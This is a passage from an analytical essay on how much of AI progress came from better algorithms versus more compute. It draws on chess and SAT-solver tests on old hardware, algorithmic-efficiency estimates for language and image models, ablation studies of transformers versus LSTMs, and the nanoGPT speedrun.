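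A rough calculation shows how long this testing would have taken in 1994. Suppose a change to the program adds five rating points, which raises its expected score against the old version from 50% to 50.7%. In a match of 100 games, luck typically moves the score by about five percentage points, which would hide the improvement. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to a third of a percentage point takes about 20,000 games (ignoring draws). A modern computer with 16 processor cores, each playing a game in half a minute, can finish them in about half a day. A 486, at four hours a game, would have needed about nine years. A company with a hundred 486s could have tested about ten such changes a year.

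Developers in 1994 could have tested changes in shorter games, but those would have favoured programs that do well with shallow searches. They could also have found the larger improvements with far fewer games. But they probably could not have built a program that owes much of its strength to hundreds of small improvements.

The objection is stronger for the language models. The 1996 laptop took 2.3 seconds to produce a token with the 15-million-parameter model. If training takes three times as much work per token and covers 20 tokens per parameter, a low figure for models this small, the same laptop would need about 66 years to train that model. It could train the 260,000-parameter model in about twelve days, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used for training, so the text also depends on modern computing. Ordinary text may be a poor substitute. *TinyStories* reports that models with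 around 125 million parameters, trained in the usual way, rarely produce coherent English beyond a few words.

The board game Go gives a similar result. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core, even with almost no search. Older programs couldn't reach that level even on large computing clusters. The commenter attributed the improvement mainly to new hardware, which had made it practical to train such networks. Someone with an old computer might have been able to run such a program but had no way to produce one.

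However, some improvements need very little computation to find. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that Donald Knuth had written to illustrate successive methods. On the 1999 computer, his solver for the older method, which tries values and backs up when they fail, solved 6 problems, while his solver for the method that replaced it solved 31. The newer method works out why a set of values failed and records the reason as a new rule, so it avoids the same mistake elsewhere in the search. Most of this gain must come from the idea, since Knuth wrote the solvers in the same style, without elaborate tuning or tricks for particular hardware. Researchers found the idea using the computers of the 1990s.

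In the digit reader, the largest single improvement came from shifting the training images by up to a pixel, which cut the mistakes from 72 to 43. A trial with 60 passes would have taken about eight days on the 1989 workstation, so anyone who thought of it could have tried it, perhaps several times. The resources needed for development are therefore a poor explanation for why LeCun's group didn't have a better digit reader in 1989, though they are a good explanation for why nobody had a Stockfish or a story-writing network in the mid-1990s.

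### Whether programmers soon use up a machine

Jacob Cannell draws a different lesson from video games in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He argues that each new generation of hardware partly resets the limit of what software can do, and that programmers such as the leading game developer John Carmack reached the new limit quickly. He considers the old Atari console "fully maxed out long ago", and points out that no engineer could make it run Unreal Engine 5, a current system for building games. If software generally catches up this fast, a large hardware overhang is unlikely to last long.

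The Atari example is weaker than it looks because Unreal Engine 5 is designed for modern hardware, so its failure to run on an Atari shows only that the Atari is slow. A better test would be whether programmers today could write a much better Atari game than programmers did in the 1980s. In chess and SAT solving, which are closer to that test, new programs greatly outperformed old ones on hardware that was ten to twenty years old. Chess programmers had left a lot of the machine's potential unused even though they had commercial competition and a world championship to motivate them.

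Cannell may be right about the slowest machines, where hippke also found little room for improvement. His claim is also more plausible if "quickly" refers to the easiest gains. A fiftyfold improvement over twenty years is only about 22% a year, and programmers may find most of the improvements they can with their current computers within a few years, then wait for faster ones to help them find the rest. In that case an old machine would look fully used to its owners, even though much better programs for it were possible.

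### From chess to general intelligence

Another commenter on Christiano's post thought that chess results would be weak evidence about AI as a whole. People choose chess for these studies because it has a long and consistent record, and choosing on that basis favors problems where progress was slow and steady. The commenter argued that in other problems, either nearly all the improvement has come from hardware or a single paper has reduced the necessary computation by twenty orders of magnitude.

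Christiano replied that he knew of very few such jumps in problems people already cared about. He also thought that machine learning, like chess programming, advances by accumulating small tricks, and that someone who studies several fields will predict a new one better than someone who studies none. That seems reasonable, but few fields have usable evidence so far. hippke wanted the same test done for speech and image recognition, where performance is harder to compare across decades.

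Also, no generally intelligent program exists to try on an old computer, so these tests can at most suggest how much better ideas might reduce the computing power such a program would need. In chess, better ideas reduced it by a factor of fifty compared with the 1995 champion, and perhaps 44,000 compared with Deep Blue. For a 1 MIPS machine to match even the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, the reduction would have to be a factor of ten million. At an improvement of 22% a year, that would take about eighty years, and hippke expects the gains on slow machines to diminish well before then. These results give McCarthy little support unless general intelligence allows much larger shortcuts than chess. They fit better with the century or more that Yudkowsky allowed for a home computer from 1995.

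## Long-run records of hardware and algorithm progress

Researchers can compare an old program directly with a new one in fields such as chess, where both programs still exist and attempt the same task. For most of AI, they have to use records of each system's release date, performance, and computing use to estimate how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods.

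### Splitting progress in two

The usual approach treats a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. If a new method reaches the old level of performance with a third of the computation, switching to it is worth as much as keeping the old method and buying three times as many machines. This gives a definition:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is 1 in a chosen base year, and 3 once the same performance takes a third as much computation.

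Suppose developers use four times as much computation each year and algorithmic efficiency triples annually. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. Researchers divide the credit using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithms of 4 and 3 are 0.60 and 0.48, which add up to 1.08, the logarithm of 12. Computation therefore gets 56% of the credit and efficiency 44%. These shares are the same after five years, when computation has grown 1,024-fold and efficiency 243-fold, although comparing those totals directly would make computation look over four times as important.

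Growth in physical compute comes from both better hardware and larger investments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year better hardware multiplies growth by 1.5, larger investments by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a product of about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, hardware contributes 17% of the total, spending 38% and algorithms 45%. On these figures, most of the growth in physical compute came from bigger budgets, which can grow without better chips. So a study that credits "compute" with most of the progress doesn't show that earlier researchers were limited to the machines they had.

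Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so AI researchers usually estimate it by taking the improvement in AI performance, subtracting what extra computation should have produced, and attributing the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this estimate to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure technological progress. The Solow residual is the economic growth left after subtracting what extra labour and capital should have produced. In AI, the remainder also includes gains from better training data and any errors in the other estimates.

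### Planning problems, games and images

Strong claims about progress in algorithms predate the current AI boom. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 report in which the US president's science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. The usual example is a production-planning problem that computers supposedly solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. By these figures, algorithms account for 61% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, a much less lopsided share than the raw numbers suggest.

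The 43,000-fold gain also comes from a single problem in an unusually good period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews other studies of linear programming, the type of mathematics such planning problems use. One found that a commercial solver became over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Another compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020 and found that better algorithms had made them nine times faster, or fifty times faster for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. A gain of 43,000 in fifteen years is a doubling every year, while these later gains are about 12% and 22% a year. The later figures leave out the main advance described in the second study, which was that new solvers could handle many problems that old ones couldn't solve at all.

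Katja Grace studied a wider range of problems for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* lists SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, planning problems with whole-number quantities, and some forms of machine learning. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware. If that comparison is in logarithms, algorithms account for a third to a half of the combined gains.

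Grace also found that most improvements were small and that progress was fairly smooth over the years. This is weak evidence against the idea that one missing insight kept good hardware idle, at least in these fields. However, people tend to collect data on fields that have made steady progress. AI Impacts notes that whole-number planning attracted attention because its performance had improved so much, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent. Ho and colleagues describe a broader survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, which covered over 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, 30–43% of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others stagnated.

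Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt networks that came after AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They found that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's level had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, it would have improved only about elevenfold in that time.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead used a statistical model to estimate that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months. The 95% confidence interval ran from under four months to over two years, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 10-fold, even with a common benchmark and a decade of data.

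### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models grow:

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. To represent better algorithms, they multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow at a constant yearly rate. A 2020 model could then perform as well as a larger 2015 model trained on more text.

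Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (*N*) times the amount of training text (*D*), so efficiency gains in the two multiply. If the parameters and text needed for a given loss each halved every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year.

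Extrapolating this trend to the period from 2014 to 2023 gives an algorithmic gain equivalent to 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew by a factor of about 22 billion. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit for better predictions, rather than for growth in effective compute, using Shapley values, which average how much each improvement helps when the improvements are added one at a time in every possible order. Larger models and more data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. Algorithms contributed about 41% between a network from 2012 and one from 2016, but only about 19% between the 2012 network and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason for the lower share is that spending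 on compute accelerated, since they found no sign that algorithms were improving more slowly.

Nobody has observed a gain as large as the factor of 22,000 in the data, and the figure is not evidence that someone in 2014 could have matched a 2023 model with 2014 hardware. The advantage of some improvements grows with the amount of computation, and Ho and colleagues warn that recent ones might do little or nothing for very small models. For example, Karpathy's miniature transformer did worse than the 1989 design.

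*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version, in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it, so improvements discovered today would be useless on an old computer. But the paper suggests that researchers who could never get more compute might find better and better uses for small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent now. Developers chose today's algorithms for their results on huge machines, so people might have found better ones for small machines if they had been limited to those.

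### Series that rise together

For all these estimates, it is hard to tell whether better algorithms or larger models caused an improvement, because developers introduced both at the same time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Suppose a model's capability score equals *k* times the natural logarithm of its effective compute, where *k* is unknown. Each year, the best models gain 0.55 points and training compute grows 4.5-fold, which adds 1.5 to the logarithm.

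| Assumed *k* | Points a year from compute | Points left for algorithms | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22-fold |

A lower *k* means that compute explains less of the improvement and that each remaining point is equivalent to more compute. If both series rise steadily, every year of data fits both rows equally well, so more years of data don't help distinguish between them.

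To get around this, researchers can compare models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with three families of Meta's Llama models. It first combines 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then estimates *k* within each family. The average *k* is 0.168, which implies that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

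This is an improvement, but it rests on only three families of four models each. The first two gave gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year. The third, Llama 3.1, had a *k* of only 0.12 and gave a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold, where 1-fold means no progress. They also had to assume that *k* stays the same over time, though a better algorithm might raise it.

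The number of researchers has grown along with computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022. Even a perfect measure of algorithmic progress would not show whether the progress came from more researchers or from the extra experiments that more computing power allowed.

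### Why current estimates disagree

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives the highest recent estimate. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through these models to get the rate of progress at that score. Between 2023 and 2025, the median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.

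For one score, the estimated rate of progress was 30,000-fold. xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, using a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, according to outside estimates. The gap reflects xAI's less efficient use of compute, not years of algorithmic progress in a week. The method also selects the model with the lowest estimated compute, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is especially likely to set the trend.

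Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors on the 2025 study, argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The author reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. He agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catching up. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close, with the author expecting a 20-fold fall in the necessary compute and Shah about 13-fold.

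Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. MIRI's estimate includes distilled models because developers do use existing models to train new ones, whereas Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them in 2025.

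The inclusive figure is a misleading guide to what old computers could have done, because nobody in 1990 had a large model to learn from.

Better training data may explain much of the apparent progress in algorithms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that a 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. But developers now spend billions of dollars on training data, filter it heavily and produce some of it with other models. Epoch AI doubts that even these changes fully account for the apparent gain.

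The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli's October 2026 paper. He combined four published rates, giving half the weight to one that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the falling price of running models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other three come from training language models, training image classifiers, and experiments that test improvements one at a time. The table converts his result and the other estimates to yearly gains.

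| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates combined | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
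| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges overlap, so the studies may be more consistent than they appear from their central figures alone. But they share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. The 2024 study, for example, assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

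Estimates of how progress divides between hardware and software vary less. Tadepalli uses three sources to calculate software's share of recent progress and gets 40%, 46% and 52%. These shares are roughly what Grace found in other fields, though all three calculations assume that hardware and algorithmic gains simply multiply.

### What could separate hardware from ideas

In the discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman replied to Vanessa Kosoy, who had objected to his argument from growth rates. He agreed that if compute and labour had risen in perfect step, the series couldn't show which contributed more, and he listed other evidence that might:

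- tests of old and new software on old and new hardware, such as the chess experiments
- studies by AI Impacts, OpenAI and Neil Thompson
- experiments that train the same kind of model with different amounts of compute
- sudden changes in hardware, such as the arrival of graphics chips that could do general calculations, or the end of the period when shrinking transistors reliably made chips faster
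- data collected by Besiroglu on whether compute or labour better predicts the results of individual papers and subfields

Shulman thought this evidence mostly showed that hardware and software both contributed to the improvement, but that hardware contributed more on a logarithmic scale, especially if it also gets credit for the algorithms it made possible.

Sudden changes in hardware are the most useful evidence for separating causes, because their timing didn't depend on the state of AI ideas. The studies by Thompson and others give more mixed evidence. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)*, which Thompson co-wrote, attributes between about half and nearly all of the progress to computing power, depending on the field. In Grace's figures, hardware also contributed more than algorithms, though possibly only slightly.

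Kosoy doubted that hardware could be so dominant, because clearly no reasonable amount of extra compute would let an old chatbot such as ELIZA compete with GPT-3, or let a traditional game-search program match AlphaGo, the neural-network Go program. Mark Xu replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that each method improves with more compute over a certain range and gains very little beyond it. A new method may be only slightly better than the old one within the old one's range, but it keeps improving long after the old one has stopped. Xu would credit most of that later improvement to hardware, even though the new method was needed to make use of it.

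The records probably can't settle who is right, because the disagreement is about how to divide credit for a gain that needed both hardware and algorithms. The same difficulty arises with the SAT solvers, where using new software and new hardware together increased the number of problems solved by far more than the sum of the increases from each alone.

Xu's view has a more testable consequence. As Kosoy pointed out, it implies that people find a suitable method fairly soon after the hardware for it becomes available. Large hardware overhangs should then be rare. But if people often find good methods decades after the hardware is available, ideas were scarcer than hardware in the meantime, however much hardware contributed to the final result.

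A period when computing power stayed roughly constant would help to test this. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved over about a year in which training compute grew little, and suggests that better data is the most likely reason. Moravec describes a much longer plateau, from 1960 to 1990, when ordinary AI programs had about 1 MIPS. Those programs presumably improved more through ideas and labour than through faster machines. But the language and image records here begin in 2012, too late to cover the plateau, and chess, which has a much longer record, was Moravec's main exception to it.

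## Experiments that isolate one improvement at a time

Experiments can separate the effects of better methods and larger computers more cleanly than historical records can. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a working system, or replace it with an older version, and retrain the system. They then measure how much more computation the altered system needs to reach the same result. If the complete system needs 10¹⁶ FLOP and the altered one needs 1.5 × 10¹⁶, the component reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.5.

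In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to better algorithms for language models. If that gain came from many improvements that work at any scale, small-scale experiments should reveal most of it.

### What small experiments could explain

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components for alternatives, usually older ones. They compared how much computation each version needed to bring its loss down to 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A model with that loss is weak, since its predictions of the next token are about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

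| Change | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A newer method of adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way to represent the order of the tokens (rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding) | 1.44-fold |
| A newer response function (SwiGLU instead of GELU) | 1.17-fold |
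| A different timetable for shrinking the adjustments during training | Under 1.05-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues tested four improvements together by building a "retro" transformer with the four old components. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern version would reduce computation 3.55-fold, but the actual reduction was 1.33-fold. They compare replacing a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. When a system's parts suit each other, replacing one part can exaggerate how much that part contributed.

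The modern transformer reduced computation only 7.9-fold at this level of loss, even compared with the kind of network people used before transformers. Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other papers of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still only about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

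### The LSTM and the transformer

The older network in these experiments is an LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Learned "gates" control what it adds to the summary and what it drops. A transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones, a step called self-attention. It can process every token of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

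Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at lower losses, which take more computation to reach. Extending the trend to typical computing budgets of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, gives an advantage of about 77-fold. The modern and retro transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate.

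The other scale-dependent improvement was a change in advice on how to divide added compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found it better to increase both equally, by a factor of about three. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but their results diverge for larger models. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the experiments.

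Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 computing budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to transformers increased efficiency 352-fold, the new advice 3.7-fold and everything else they counted 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Better data, untested improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

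The estimate extrapolates to a 2023 budget more than ten thousand times that of the largest experiment. Changing the difference between the two fitted exponents by 25% can move the total as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

Other evidence suggests that even more of the gain depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with computation, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant twofold gain.

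If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the steady algorithmic progress in the historical records didn't require a steady supply of new ideas. Once developers had the transformer, its lead over the LSTM kept growing as they trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design, each with more compute than the last, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM and nothing over an ordinary transformer. They estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade for someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold they expect from Moore's law.

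### The same idea on a desktop and on a cluster

The fitted formulas show how the transformer's advantage depends on the machine. Gundlach and colleagues first subtract 1.9 from the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest falls with training compute, *L* for the LSTM and *T* for the transformer:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *L*^−0.067

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *T*^−0.093

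Setting the two losses equal and rearranging gives the transformer's advantage:

*L*/*T* ≈ *L*^0.28 / 4,200

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore almost doubles the advantage. Suppose researchers train an LSTM for 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, on each of the machines below. The last column shows how long a transformer would need on the same machine to do equally well.

| Machine | LSTM's training compute | Transformer's advantage | Time for the transformer |
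|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop of 1997, 10⁸ FLOP/s | 10¹³ FLOP | 1.0-fold | 27 hours |
| 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3.8-fold | 7 hours |
| 10¹² FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 14-fold | 2 hours |
| Cluster of 1,000 chips, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 340-fold | 5 minutes |

The desktop figure treats Moravec's 100 MIPS for 1997 as 10⁸ FLOP/s. Only the result for 10¹⁷ FLOP is within the range of the experiments. The others extrapolate the formulas far above and below that range, so they illustrate the effect rather than measure it.

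Someone who tried both designs on the desktop for a day would see almost no difference, so they would have no reason to prefer the unfamiliar one and could reasonably drop it. Operation counts also don't reflect one of the transformer's main attractions, that it can process a whole text in parallel. This ability would have been little use on a desktop with one processor.

The designer here takes the idea seriously and tests it, so this problem is different from flinching. Thinking harder about faster computers wouldn't have corrected the result. If the designer published the failure, it might discourage later researchers more than if nothing had been published.

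### Misleading results from small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales. They also tested language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. With sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, the smaller model needed about twice as much computation as the unmodified version. With multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing intermediate results, it needed about 1.5 times as much. The larger model needed only slightly more computation with either method than without it.

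A laboratory with only the smaller model would probably have dropped both methods, yet developers have since used multi-query attention in large models such as PaLM. However, its main benefit there is that the trained model runs faster, which a test of training efficiency does not measure at any model size. The results for the larger model are also hard to interpret. Both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should count as a gain by Sanderson and colleagues' own definition.

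Small tests can also make an idea look too good. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention) together reduced computation 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but eventually hurts when it is plentiful. So researchers with small computers could adopt techniques that stop working on large ones, as well as reject ideas that would have worked there.

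The most extreme case may be reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Forethought says probably produced the largest recent leap in AI performance. This method reinforces whatever led the model to a correct answer, so a model that never gets one right has nothing to learn from. The method would therefore look worthless when tested on models below a certain size. Forethought considers the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive.

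Forethought also argues that more computation makes good ideas easier to recognize. On a modern cluster, a badly built transformer might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, but the gain would still be obvious. On a small machine, a similar mistake could hide the whole advantage. Plenty of computing power can therefore make up for some lack of skill in implementing an idea, as well as for a lack of insight.

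The computers of 2000 may have been powerful enough to reveal the transformer's advantage. At 1,000 MIPS, a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP takes about twelve days, and the formulas give a 3.8-fold advantage at that scale. A patient researcher might have noticed that. They would still have needed to think of the design, get it working with much cruder training methods, and fit it into the memory of the time, and each failed attempt could have taken another twelve days.

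### How much computation the discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements in the training of two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the computation that researchers actually used for the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of their hardware. The last column below converts some of his totals into time on a 1,000 MIPS computer, the level Moravec gave for AI programs in 2000.

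| Improvement | Total compute | Hardware speed | Time at 10⁹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 285 years |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 8.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1,300 years |
| FlashAttention | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20,000 years |
| ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Not applicable |

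A quarter of the improvements took negligible computation. Many of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that they were faster, without fully training a model. But researchers might still need many chips, for example to test a method for coordinating a thousand of them.

Barnett studied whether governments could slow progress by limiting access to compute. He found that about half of the improvements would have fitted within a limit set at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or at eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The transformer, the most valuable improvement, fits within both limits, so it needed fairly little compute. Barnett concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

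These limits are strict only by recent standards. Eight H100s can perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is eight million times the speed of the 1,000 MIPS computer. Half of the discoveries would fit on eight H100s, but that is little evidence of what people could have discovered in 1990 or 2000.

The totals also leave out failed experiments that researchers never published, earlier work that the improvement built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the full development compute was higher. But researchers tend to use the computers they have and might have managed with smaller experiments, so the minimum compute a discovery requires could be lower than the totals. Barnett found that the compute used in these papers grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. The gap could mean that improvements are getting harder to find, or just that laboratories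 have bigger budgets.

### Races on fixed hardware

Eight H100s are also the official machine for the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, and training must bring its loss on a standard collection of web text below 3.28. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. Because the hardware stays the same, any speedup must come from better methods or software.

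*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* lists the early records, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers the 2025 records. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that set a later record, and Wang (2026) reported the most recent time below.

| Record | Training time |
|---|---|
| Starting program, 2024 | 45 minutes |
| Tuned settings and rotary position encoding | 31.4 minutes |
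| Muon, a new method of adjusting the parameters | 24.9 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Later in 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Aster, early 2026 | 95 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds |

This is a 35-fold improvement in about two years without faster hardware. However, the starting program resembled GPT-2, so early contestants could borrow ideas that other researchers had published since 2019. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the gain over the period since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. It estimates that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, while using the chips more efficiently contributed only about 1.1-fold.

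Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, doesn't expect some of the tricks to work on larger models, though the overall speedup was only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At least one invention, Muon, did carry over to a much larger system. *Aster* notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a leading Chinese model, used Muon to train it.

The contest also shows how better methods can ease a hardware constraint on research. The machine could complete 32 runs a day when each took 45 minutes, and it can complete about 1,100 now that each takes 77 seconds. Contestants can therefore run 35 times as many tests, although the remaining improvements are smaller and take more runs to detect.

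Running more trials doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents do about 10,000 runs in a version of the contest that fixed the model's design and data. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new methods and needed human records to keep improving. Human contestants might have done better with 10,000 runs.

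### Data and wider ability

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to its other abilities. They also usually hold the training data constant. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to address both problems. They chose a published model design and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

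Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The comparison starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch to transformers. The small gain from later designs fits reasonably well with Gundlach and colleagues' results and with *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The latter attributes perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018 to changes in the core learning method, though that estimate relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' paper.

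*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that data was the main source of improvement. Gundlach is more sceptical, because he thinks GPT-2's developers wasted much of their computation by going through a small collection of text many times, and could have trained the model far more efficiently with more text of the same quality. He guesses that better quality alone made training only 2 to 4 times more efficient. The measured gain also depends on the benchmark, since a model can score well just because its training text resembles the questions.

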